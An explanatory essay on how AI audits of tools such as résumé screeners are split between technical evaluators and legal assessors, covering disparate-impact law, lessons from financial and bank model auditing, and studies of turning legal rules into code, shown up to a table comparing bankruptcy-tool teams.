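# Dividing AI audits between technical and legal experts, and what is lost between them

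## Who does what in an AI audit

In an AI audit, auditors examine an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and report a conclusion. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own commitments. The work usually needs two kinds of expert. A technical evaluator (an engineer, statistician or data scientist) designs and runs the tests. A legal assessor (a lawyer or compliance expert) judges what the rule requires and whether the results meet it. An ethicist may take that role where the standard is ethical rather than legal. The organisation being audited is called the auditee.

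Technical and legal experts cannot easily check each other's work. A statistician who receives a lawyer's memo has to trust its reading of the statute, and a lawyer who receives a table of results has to trust the sampling behind it. A handoff is a point where one group passes a question, a specification, data or a result to another group that relies on it. An audit can go wrong at a handoff even if everyone did their own part competently.

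### How an audit differs from a test, a risk assessment and legal advice

A test produces a measurement. An engineer might find, for example, that a hiring tool advances 40% of the women who apply. An audit adds a criterion for whether 40% is acceptable and a verdict on whether the tool meets it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), from the auditing firm BABL AI, defines its version of an audit as an independent external evaluation that determines whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a regulation. Its criteria are conditions that an auditor can verify or observe, each clear enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on it. A system must meet all of them to count as compliant.

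A risk assessment does not have to end in a verdict. Lam and colleagues describe its output as open-ended, such as a list of possible harms ranked by priority, with reasons for the ranking. A risk assessor might therefore notice that a hiring tool marks down applicants with career breaks, which an auditor applying a fixed criterion about race and sex could miss.

Legal advice addresses some of the same questions as an audit, but it is written for the client. A lawyer advising an employer works for that employer, and legal privilege (protection that lets a client withhold certain communications with lawyers from courts and opponents) can keep the advice confidential. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) suggested that employers analyse their workforce data under privilege, because an opponent in court may otherwise obtain a candid self-assessment. Lam and colleagues,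 by contrast, want auditors to be free of conflicts of interest and audit results to reach the public, at least in restricted form. One lawyer could be competent to both advise and audit, but would struggle to do both for the same tool.

Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on a review of assessment efforts across industry, academia and government, Bogen reported that people use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red teaming" (deliberate probing for failures) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. Bogen sorts these activities by how specific the question is, from an open search for unknown harms to a check on one number, and by how independent the assessor is. A check on one number lets readers compare companies, but it is a poor way to discover a new form of discrimination. An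 outsider with no ties to the company can criticise it freely but may lack the access to find out much.

The auditor may test the system directly, or the auditee may run the tests and submit the evidence for the auditor to check. Lam and colleagues built their procedure on the auditee's own tests, partly for efficiency and partly because auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Leaving the tests to the auditee also adds a handoff, because the auditor must rely on the auditee's account of them.

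### Disparate impact, the rule behind many hiring audits

In the United States, much of the auditing of hiring tools draws on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without intent to discriminate. The doctrine grew out of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

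A claim that reaches trial goes through three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out from the statute:

1. Unequal effect. The person complaining must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. Business justification. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
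3. Less discriminatory alternative. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt another practice that would serve the same legitimate need with a smaller disparity.

The word "particular" in the first step matters to an auditor. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court rejected a claim based on the difference in racial make-up between two groups of workers, because the plaintiffs had not tied the gap to a specific hiring practice. By the same logic, an auditor can learn little about a company's résumé-screening tool from figures for its whole workforce.

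Technical evaluators already have a measure for the first step, the impact ratio. It is one group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who advance) divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

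Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. If one fewer woman had advanced, 39 instead of 40, it would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold. As Gerchick and colleagues point out, the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has described it as "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.78 does not prove a violation, because it bears only on the first step and the employer may have a good justification. A violation is also possible when the ratio is 0.85.

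The second step has no comparable number. Title VII does not define business necessity, and lawyers disagree sharply about it. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it (broadly, shown by approved methods that it relates to the job). In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It reads the doctrine as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Justice Department summarised the employer's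 burden as showing that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful for a valid business purpose.

Zheliabovskii (2026) explained in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion does not amend the statute or end private lawsuits. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, and the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The Labor Department's rescission of its rules for federal contractors, effective October 26, 2026, also removed regulations that included the guidelines, according to HR Daily Advisor's *DOL Guts OFCCP Regulations*. The National Law Review stressed that the statutory test survives these changes. Two legal assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same ratio of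 0.7 and the same thin evidence of job-relatedness, depending on whose reading of the statute they follow. If an audit report names only "disparate impact" as its rule, readers cannot see which reading the assessor followed.

### Six steps with a résumé-screening tool

Suppose an employer commissions an audit of its hiring software, which reads résumés and decides which applicants get an interview. The audit has six steps: choosing the rule, turning it into a test, setting the pass criterion, gathering data and running the test, judging the result, and reporting it.

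The legal assessor usually chooses the rule after asking the employer where it hires and for what jobs. Here the rule is disparate impact by sex under Title VII. Along with the name of the statute, the assessor should give the technical evaluator the groups to compare, the decision to examine and the relevant period.

Operationalisation turns a rule written in words into something an evaluator can measure. The evaluator usually drafts the specification, in which "unequal effect" becomes the impact ratio for women and men who applied for a given job in a given year. Some choices in the draft look like data cleaning but may have legal consequences. For example, the evaluator has to decide whether a person who abandoned the form halfway counts as an applicant. If recruiters sometimes override the software, the evaluator also has to decide whether "advance" means that the software recommended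 the applicant or that the applicant got the interview. The specification ought to go back to the legal assessor with such choices stated explicitly.

The team then sets the pass criterion, the condition a result must meet for the auditor to conclude that the employer satisfies the requirement, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The legal assessor mainly makes this decision because it determines how much inequality the audit allows, but the evaluator has to advise on whether the data can support the criterion. With only a dozen applicants, a single interview can move the ratio across the threshold.

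The evaluator depends on the employer's staff or the software vendor for the data, because they hold the records and decide how to export them. The evaluator then computes the ratio. The legal assessor should receive the resulting 0.8 with an account of which records were missing, what the evaluator excluded and how much the figure might change under other reasonable choices.

Judging the result is again mostly legal work. At 0.8 the tool meets the criterion, but at 0.7 the legal assessor would want to know whether its rankings relate to job performance and whether another version would narrow the gap. Both questions are partly technical, so the work returns to the evaluator. The second can be harder, because a fairer version may predict slightly less well, and someone has to decide how much accuracy the employer must give up. That problem came to dominate an audit of the credit model used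 by Upstart, an online lender.

Whoever leads the audit usually drafts the report. The evaluator checks the figures, the legal assessor checks the conclusions, and the employer may ask for changes before anyone else sees the text. The report's readers (a regulator, a customer, a rejected applicant) took no part in the earlier steps and cannot reconstruct what it leaves out.

### Three kinds of loss at a handoff

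Technical and legal experts sometimes use the same term to mean different things. A statistician may use "bias" to mean that a method of estimation is wrong in a consistent direction, while to a lawyer it suggests unlawful discrimination. An evaluator who writes "we found no bias in the sample" and an assessor who reads "no bias" can both believe that they agree. The public can misread the term too. News outlets described New York City's hiring law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", although, as Gerchick and colleagues note, the law requires a "bias audit" and sets no threshold that the results must meet. Arguing over terms at least exposes the difference, but Bogen warns that groups without an agreed definition can stall for months or years.

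A caveat or a piece of evidence can also be lost between the evaluator and the legal assessor. Imagine that 20 more people applied to the employer without stating their sex, and 4 of them advanced. The evaluator leaves them out of the calculation and records this in a footnote. The legal assessor copies the 0.8 into a memo without the footnote. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 44/120, or about 0.37, and the impact ratio about 0.73, well under the threshold. The memo therefore supports a conclusion that the data don't justify, even though nobody misstated anything.

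The remaining kind of loss occurs when nobody makes a decision because each side thinks it belongs to the other. For example, nobody may search for a less discriminatory alternative. The technical evaluator may regard the search as part of the legal argument and wait for instructions, while the legal assessor may assume that the engineers compared several versions of the model before choosing one. Pass criteria can also go undecided. An evaluator may set the threshold at 0.8 because the figure is familiar, and the assessor may take it for a considered statistical judgement.

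Some of these losses are harder to detect than others. A reader can spot a missing footnote by comparing the evaluator's notes with the memo. A shifted meaning is harder to catch because the wording may match in both documents, so the reader has to compare definitions. A decision that nobody made may not appear in any document, so a reviewer can notice the gap only with a list of the decisions the audit required.

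### When the standard is ethical

Lawyers disagree, as the dispute over business necessity shows, but they have a binding text and earlier rulings to reason from, and a court can eventually settle the matter for the parties. An ethicist who takes the legal assessor's role often has neither a binding text nor a court. Two ethicists could accept every figure in the résumé example and still disagree, one holding that men and women should advance at equal rates and the other that equally qualified applicants should have equal chances, whatever the overall rates. A third might object that applicants never learned that software had screened them, which selection rates do not measure.

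Ethicists can work from professional codes and companies' published principles, but these tend to be general, and a company can rewrite its own. The same difficulty arises in assessing frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability) against their developers' safety commitments. The requirement that criteria permit an unambiguous opinion is therefore harder to meet in an ethical audit. For example, "the tool treats applicants fairly" is too ambiguous, while "applicants with equal scores on the work-sample test advance at equal rates" comes much closer to meeting the requirement. Someone has to choose among the possible criteria and, without a statute to cite, give reasons that the technical evaluator and the eventual reader can examine.

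## Choosing who leads and how specialists are brought in

An employer that commissions an audit of its hiring software must decide who signs the report. The signatory usually chooses what to ask the other experts and how much of their answers to include. Audit teams can divide the work in four main ways. Engineers can run the tests and leave the judgement to lawyers, a lead auditor can hire specialists in both fields, a law firm can lead and hire technical experts, or engineers and lawyers can do every step together. Financial-statement auditing has the most developed rules on using specialists' work, because accountants often depend on valuers, actuaries and engineers for figures they cannot check alone.

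### Engineers test and lawyers judge afterwards

When engineers test first, the lawyer is responsible for the conclusion but has little influence on the evidence. This is easy to organise, since each group does its part once and doesn't attend the other's meetings, but the engineers may test the wrong thing. Suppose they compare the software's recommendations for women and men, and the lawyer then decides that the relevant practice is the recruiters' final choice of whom to interview. The team has to ask the employer for new data and run the test again, or the lawyer has to make do with the wrong comparison. The weakest handoff is the early one, where the legal rule becomes a test specification, because the lawyer may not see the specification until the results are finished.

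Separating the technical and legal work helps independence, because a lawyer who did not design the test has no reason to defend it. But the lawyer has to understand the test well enough to challenge it.

Banks deal with that difficulty by having technical experts check other technical experts' work. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, developers build and test a model, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. Validators then examine its assumptions and data and compare its outputs with what happened. Internal auditors check whether the bank's procedures are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the earlier work. The guidance calls the aim "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find flaws, the independence to stay objective and the standing in the bank to get the model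 changed.

For fifteen years the main reference was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued jointly in 2011. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models among the other documents they withdrew. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", so a bank has some freedom in how it separates the roles.

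The new guidance is also not binding. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, and they expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), although the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use both. An AI auditor can copy the banks' division of labour but cannot cite this guidance as requiring it.

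The banks' system is also an imperfect precedent for AI audits. Lam and colleagues class model evaluations under SR 11-7 as self-assessment, because the bank or its contractors examine the bank's own models. The Federal Reserve also defines model risk by its possible financial consequences. A validator could approve a lending model because it predicts defaults well, and never ask whether it disadvantages black applicants. A legal assessor would still have to raise that question.

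### A lead auditor hires specialists

A financial auditor giving an opinion on a company's accounts can hire a petroleum engineer to examine the stated value of an oil field, or an actuary to examine the stated cost of future pensions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its staff publication *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) also lists legal interpretation among the jobs that often involve specialists. In an AI audit built on this pattern, the lead auditor might be neither an engineer nor a lawyer and would hire both.

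The PCAOB's *AS 1210* is the US standard for auditors who hire specialists from outside their firm. Before the work begins, the auditor assesses the specialist's skill, experience and any ties to the audited company, and should not use anyone who lacks the necessary skill. The two then agree on what the specialist will do, including who tests the company's data and who evaluates the assumptions and methods, and the auditor documents the agreement. The auditor also tells the specialist about the relevant accounting rules and likely problems. When the specialist's report arrives, the auditor checks that it matches the agreed work and fits the other evidence.

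If the specialist's report contains a disclaimer or limitation that affects its use, the auditor ordinarily has to do more work or ask the specialist to do it. Under that rule, a lead auditor in the résumé example could not simply have dropped the footnote about missing data.

AS 1210 does not apply to specialists in information technology (IT) or income tax, because the PCAOB treats both as areas within accounting and auditing. The lead auditor supervises these specialists under a separate standard for the audit team. AI auditors can similarly treat a data scientist either as an outsider whose report they evaluate or as a team member whose work they supervise. Treating the data scientist as an outsider makes the handoff more formal, but the lead auditor may not see the choices behind the figures until the report arrives.

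Many other countries base their rules on ISA 620, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It similarly requires the auditor to evaluate the expert's findings, the important assumptions and methods behind them, and the relevance, completeness and accuracy of the source data. In January 2026 the IAASB (2026) added an explicit ban on using an expert who lacks the necessary competence, or whose objectivity is under a threat that the auditor cannot reduce to an acceptable level. The ban applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains that the earlier text had only implied the ban, and that several respondents wanted it made explicit so that auditors would apply it consistently.

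The US and international standards differ on when an auditor may use a specialist who is not fully objective. Under AS 1210, the auditor may use a less objective specialist after doing extra checks on the data, assumptions and methods. Under the amended ISA 620, safeguards may also make it acceptable to use such a specialist, but if they are not enough, the auditor has to find someone else. The IAASB gives the example of an expert who played a significant role in preparing the information under audit. The equivalent in a hiring audit would be a consultant who helped tune the résumé-screening model and now offers to test it.

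The lead auditor is responsible for the conclusion, even on matters that only the specialist understands. Under *ISA (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)*, the UK edition of the standard issued by the audit regulator, the FRC, the auditor has "sole responsibility" for the opinion, and hiring an expert does not reduce it. This gives readers one party to hold to account, but the client pays for both the specialist's work and the lead auditor's time reviewing it.

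An auditor's review of a specialist's work can be superficial. PCAOB staff found that some auditors had put a report by the company's own specialist in the audit file without evaluating it. Others had tested the financial data that the company gave its specialist, but not the geological data behind an estimate of reserves or the employee records behind a pension calculation. Someone auditing an AI hiring tool could make the same mistake by checking the arithmetic of an impact ratio without checking whether the employer had supplied every application.

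The weakest handoff here is from the specialist's report to the lead auditor's conclusion. Griffith (2019), in *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values*, studied this handoff in audits of fair values (estimates of what an asset would sell for) by interviewing 28 auditors and 14 valuation specialists. The auditors did not fully accept the specialists' work and tended to make it conform to their own views. Griffith concluded that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight". Interviews cannot establish how often this leads to a wrong opinion, but they describe one way a specialist's disagreement can disappear before the report reaches a reader.

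An auditor's view of the client can also affect how much weight a specialist's caveats receive. Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, found that caveats improved auditors' judgements when they thought the client less credible. Those who thought the client more credible discounted the caveats and judged a biased estimate more reasonable. A lead auditor who has worked with the same software vendor for years might therefore read a statistician's warning less carefully than a newcomer would.

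Sometimes the lead auditor understands the warning and overrules it. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Auditors* (2017) describes KPMG's audit of New Century Financial, a mortgage company. KPMG's specialists documented problems with the company's finances, but the audit partner ignored them and let New Century file its statements uncorrected. The specialists had no power to stop the partner, so better definitions or a clearer report would not have helped.

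Longer chains of subcontractors add to the problem. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. An auditor may subcontract specialised work, such as examining how an algorithm functions or assessing risks to fundamental rights. The platform must ensure that the subcontractors are independent, although most of what it knows about them comes through the lead auditor. Subcontractors who want more work have a reason to soften their criticism, and the lead auditor may leave out what remains. Terzis and colleagues point out that lead auditors of multinational companies already struggle to supervise local auditors, even when both are doing ordinary accounting.

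### A law firm leads and hires technical experts

A law firm can be the lead auditor, as in the Upstart review. The lawyers are then responsible for the conclusion and choose the legal rule before anyone runs a test, so careful testing is less likely to address the wrong legal question. The client pays for legal time throughout the audit as well as for the technical work.

A law firm's independence depends on its role. A firm acting as the company's counsel may keep unfavourable findings under privilege, while a firm that the company and its critics jointly appoint as a monitor is in a better position to publish them. A statistician working for the company's counsel may also feel pressure to support the company's defence.

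Technical findings are most likely to be lost when lawyers turn them into a legal conclusion. A statistician hired to calculate impact ratios for one job might notice that the vendor updated the software mid-year and that women did worse afterward. If the contract requires one annual ratio, that finding may end up in an appendix or be left out. The statistician may also never see how the lawyers describe the ratio. AS 1210 requires the auditor to inform the specialist and review the specialist's report, but it does not give the specialist a right to check the auditor's final wording. A law firm could easily grant that right by contract.

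### When a legal question becomes a deliverable

Terzis and colleagues object more broadly to leaving audits to professional firms, arguing that this turns questions once open to research and public dispute into "deliverables for professionals". They are thinking mainly of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), but a law firm that sells the same audit to many clients would have similar incentives.

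Terzis and colleagues start from the breadth of the Digital Services Act. Platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes, which have no agreed measure, and the auditor must reach an opinion with "reasonable assurance", a term financial auditors use for work with familiar, repeatable procedures. The platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. If the auditor has reservations about them, it can still issue a "positive with comments" opinion, and the platform can revise the benchmarks for the following year. Terzis and colleagues expect the two sides to settle on benchmarks that suit them both, with little outside influence. An auditor may also leave out elements it could not audit, provided it explains why, and Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will use this clause to avoid the social questions hardest to measure. For example, an auditor could check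 only that the platform completed its risk assessment on time, instead of investigating whether its recommendation system distorts public debate.

The argument is a forecast based on incentives, not a finding about completed audits. Its evidence comes from legal texts, companies' consultation responses, the firms' marketing and the history of accounting. Standard deliverables also have advantages. Lam and colleagues want standardised public criteria so that readers can see what an auditor checked and interpret the result. Google, in a consultation response that Terzis and colleagues cite, warned that different auditors would apply "reasonable assurance" inconsistently in such a new field. The danger is greatest when the auditee and its auditor write the standard between themselves. Terzis and colleagues think EU rules offer some protection by requiring auditors to name the responsible staff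 and attach their contracts to the report, which regulators could use to check whether the team had the right mix of expertise.

### One joint team does every step

Lawyers, engineers and sometimes ethicists can instead write the specification, examine the data and draft the conclusion together. They share responsibility for the conclusion unless they appoint one person to sign it. This is probably the most expensive arrangement, because people spend time on steps outside their own field. For instance, the lawyer sits through the data cleaning, but can object to a choice while it is still easy to change.

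Z-Inspection, an assessment process developed by the computer scientist Roberto Zicari and colleagues, gives such a team a way to connect technical findings to ethical requirements. Experts from different fields study how people use a system and describe the problems they find in their own words. They then map each problem to the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI, whose seven requirements include human oversight, transparency and fairness. One Z-Inspection assessment examined software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. If call handlers ignored such a system's alerts, an engineer might classify this as a problem of technical reliability and an ethicist might classify it as one of human oversight, and they would have to discuss the difference when mapping the problem. Z-Inspection typically ends in recommendations, so it is closer to a risk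 assessment than to an audit with a pass criterion.

A joint team has fewer formal handoffs, so its weakest is probably the last, from the team to anyone outside it. Members may settle an important question in conversation and never write down the answer or the objections. Independence can also suffer, because everyone who judges the result helped choose the test and can't look at it afresh.

### Whether closer teams make better audits

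People who favour integration can point to the harm that poor relations between specialists can do. Bauer, Estep and Malsch interviewed auditors and IT specialists at the Big Four firms for *One Team or Two?* (2019). The auditors said that both groups belonged to one team, while the IT specialists felt that auditors saw them as a separate team and "a necessary evil". The two groups talked often and openly when relationships were good, but in difficult relationships they often competed for status and made little effort to understand how their work fitted together. Bauer and colleagues conclude that difficult relationships put auditors at risk of relying on a company's IT systems without enough support for doing so.

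An experiment by one of the same researchers supports some separation. In *Auditor Integration of IT Specialist Input on Internal Control Issues*, Estep (2016) gave experienced auditors four cases about weaknesses in a client's internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's financial records accurate. Only some of the weaknesses involved IT. The auditors judged how serious each one was, received an IT specialist's opinion and then gave a final judgement. Estep varied how accurate the opinion was and how the specialist was described. Some auditors read that the specialist was a core member of their team who sat with them at the client's office, while others read that the specialist sat elsewhere and belonged to the team only as an obligation.

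Auditors who felt less closely tied to the specialist gave the specialist's opinion more weight on an IT problem, where the specialist knew more than they did. On a problem outside IT, they were also better at telling an accurate opinion from an inaccurate one. Estep's explanation is that people see members of their own group as similar to themselves, so they trust those members more readily but notice their separate expertise less. In the published version, Estep (2021) reported that the more severe control problems drove these results. Giving the specialist more weight on IT problems improves an audit only if the specialist is right, which the auditors were less able to judge.

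Bauer and colleagues looked at whether the groups respect each other and communicate, while Estep looked at whether auditors see the specialist as one of their own. The two studies are compatible because colleagues can talk every day and still remember that they know different things. Neither study involved lawyers and AI evaluators, who share less training than auditors and IT specialists do and may need to talk more just to understand each other.

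The evidence favours involving specialists early and having each expert write a separate judgement. PCAOB staff describe a similar practice at some audit firms, where specialists take part from the first risk assessment through to reporting. At other firms, they report, the team agrees on a clear division of responsibilities. In the résumé audit, the statistician and the lawyer would write the specification together. The statistician would then record, before seeing the lawyer's draft, whether the data can support a conclusion at a threshold of 0.8. If the lawyer disagreed, the lead auditor would have to explain in writing which view the report adopts and why.

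## Turning a legal rule into a test

The specification for the résumé audit will consist mostly of database fields, dates and formulas, but choosing them also determines what the legal rule requires in practice. People who make these choices separately can produce very different tests, even for a rule as simple as a speed limit.

### One drive, 52 programs

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti presented an experiment called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* at a conference on robotics and law. Fifty-two programmers received the same driving data, and each wrote a program to detect speeding and issue tickets, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The programmers did not collaborate, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

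The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled the speed limits by hand. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the paper's account of the instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another also received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and a third group heard the researchers explain that specification.

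Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023), an article from the law school where Hartzog later taught, gives counts for two groups. The group that followed the letter of the law issued 498 tickets for a 66-minute drive, although the driver rarely exceeded the limit and never by more than 10 miles per hour. A group that followed the "intent of the law" issued one ticket. The passage in Ars Technica mentions no "intent" group, and Beyer does not say how much the counts varied within either group. The two counts therefore illustrate how widely the programs' results differed, but they are a poor measure of how much the instructions affected those results.

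Part of the disagreement arose because a speed limit doesn't define what counts as one offence. The car's computer supplied a stream of readings, so a programmer could treat each reading above the limit as a separate offence or group consecutive readings into a single offence. A police officer with a speed gun seldom has to make that choice. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin above the limit. Officers usually tolerate an extra 5 to 10 miles per hour, and in the experiment hills pushed the car over the limit even with cruise control set exactly at it.

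The programmers could not answer either question from the data, and they had no legal training. When the researchers asked them whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who wanted a secret exemption for herself. Shay and colleagues cautioned governments against outsourcing this kind of coding, because small details can change the outcome and someone with rule-making authority should decide them. An audit team has no such authority, so its legal assessor can only judge which reading a court or regulator would probably accept, and record the reasons.

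### Five choices in a specification

An audit specification has to define at least the unit of analysis, the population, the terms, the exceptions and the output.

The unit of analysis is whatever the evaluator counts. For speeding it might be a sensor reading or an episode, and for hiring a person or an application. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced, so the women's impact ratio was 0.8 when counted by person. But some people apply for several jobs. If the women sent 160 applications and got 44 interviews, while the men sent 125 and got 50, the selection rates per application were 0.275 and 0.40, and the ratio falls to about 0.69. An engineer may count applications because the vendor's database has one row for each. A lawyer would want to know which count matches the hiring practice someone might challenge.

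The population is everyone whose treatment the test should cover, over a stated period. Dropping applicants who lacked a required qualification, on the grounds that the employer could not have hired them anyway, can hide the effect of the requirement itself, which may be unlawful. One of the requirements that the Supreme Court held unlawful in *Griggs* was a high school education, and removing everyone without a diploma would have hidden that requirement's effect.

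Even people who know some law can disagree about what a rule's terms mean. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites work by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained people translated the Australian Copyright Act into code. Their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. In a hiring audit, "position" could be such a term. If an employer advertises for warehouse supervisors in Newark and Albany, the evaluator can treat the jobs as one position or two, and pooling the figures could hide a large gap in one city.

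Exceptions are easy to miss because statutes often put the general rule first and qualify it later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduces a programming language that follows this structure and illustrates it with the US tax rule on selling a home. Someone who has owned and lived in the home for two of the previous five years need not count the gain as income. The next paragraph caps the untaxed gain at $250,000. One later provision raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and another denies the whole benefit to anyone who has used it in the past two years. A third gives some surviving spouses the higher cap if the couple met the conditions immediately before the death. If a programmer stopped at the $250,000 cap, the program would still run, but it would give many couples the wrong answer.

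Merigoux and colleagues found a real omission of this sort in OpenFisca, an open-source project that contains the code of the French state's benefits simulator. One article of the Social Security Code lifts the income cap on family benefits for one-child families in overseas territories. OpenFisca's code applied the cap to these families until the researchers reported the mistake and the project corrected it.

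Some exceptions depend on the date. In 2015, South Korea introduced new revenue ceilings for companies to count as small or medium enterprises, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Firms that had qualified under the old rules kept the status until March 31, 2018, but this provision appears only in the notes at the end of the amending decree. Bae wrote a program for the rules and compared its answers with 10,901 yearly disclosures by listed companies. Agreement rose from 83–86% to 89–90% once the program included that provision. Lawyers can also read the provision in two ways on what happened to these firms after March 2018. Where the readings gave different answers, the disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of 189 cases. Companies can misread the law too, so the disclosures don't settle which reading is correct.

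A test's output can be a number, a yes or no for each case, or a list of doubtful cases for a person to examine. If the only possible outputs are "violation" and "no violation", someone must resolve every doubtful case in advance. Hartzog made this point to Ars Technica about traffic enforcement, where officers and judges can otherwise use their discretion after the event. An audit team can keep some of that discretion by having the test set aside certain cases, such as applicants whose records conflict, for the legal assessor to decide. The team still has to choose any numerical threshold separately.

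### Working from a lawyer's summary

Programmers who write legal software often work from a summary of the statute instead of its text. The summary is one kind of intermediate representation, meaning a flowchart, outline or specification that someone prepares from the legal text as a basis for the test or program.

Merigoux and colleagues studied how French administrative agencies build such software. Lawyers in the legal department read the statutes and write a detailed specification in ordinary language, which should state every interpretation the program needs. Programmers in the IT department turn the specification into code, often without going back to the statute. Lawyers then write test cases to check the result.

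In practice the division of labour is less tidy. Programmers and lawyers at one prominent French administration told Merigoux and colleagues that the specifications were often incomplete or ambiguous, and that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers to clarify them. Tight budgets also limited the number and quality of the test cases. Merigoux and colleagues offer their own programming language as the remedy, which gives them some reason to stress the problem, and they do not report how many people they interviewed. Still, the same problems could easily arise in an AI audit. If an important interpretation is settled by phone and nobody writes it down, a later reviewer can find it only by working backwards from the code.

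Test cases also offer weak protection when the same lawyers write both the tests and the specification. If the lawyers overlook the exception for overseas families, the programmers can implement the specification faithfully and the program can pass every test, but overseas families will still get the wrong amount. Bae warns about the same problem in research on legal software, where a program can score well because it applies the same interpretation of the law as the grader.

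A specification can contradict itself. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of ambiguity in Italian electoral law, describes a case from New South Wales, Australia. The legislation was unclear about which transfer of votes counted as the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same stage of the count. The official specification explained the procedure in both prose and pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), and the two versions conflicted. The certified software followed the defective reading, which changed the result of a council election.

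### Fifteen attempts at a bankruptcy statute

Many scholars recommend putting a legal expert on the programming team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested that advice in *Code-ifying the Law* by recording people as they built legal software. They recruited 19 computer scientists and 6 law students through a large US public university and formed 15 teams. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and the other six each worked with a law student. The computer scientists had industry experience but no graduate training in law. The law students had worked in legal jobs but had never taken a college computer science course.

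Each team received an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and had to build a web tool that takes details of a person's circumstances and predicts whether the extract applies to them. The extract lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. It covers debts from fraud and similar wrongs, family support such as alimony, and certain education debts. A court can still cancel an education debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship".

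Courts agree that each debt needs a separate assessment. Someone who owes both child support and a student loan needs two answers, because the child support will survive bankruptcy but the loan might not. Escher and colleagues invented debtors with different combinations of debts and checked whether each tool gave correct advice on all of them. Only 2 of the 15 tools had the correct structure, one from the nine teams of computer scientists and one from the six mixed pairs.

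The mixed pairs did handle "undue hardship" differently:

| What the tool did | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | Computer scientist and law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice on all three types of debt | 1 | 1 |
| Left users to interpret "undue hardship" | 6 | 0 |
| Took a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
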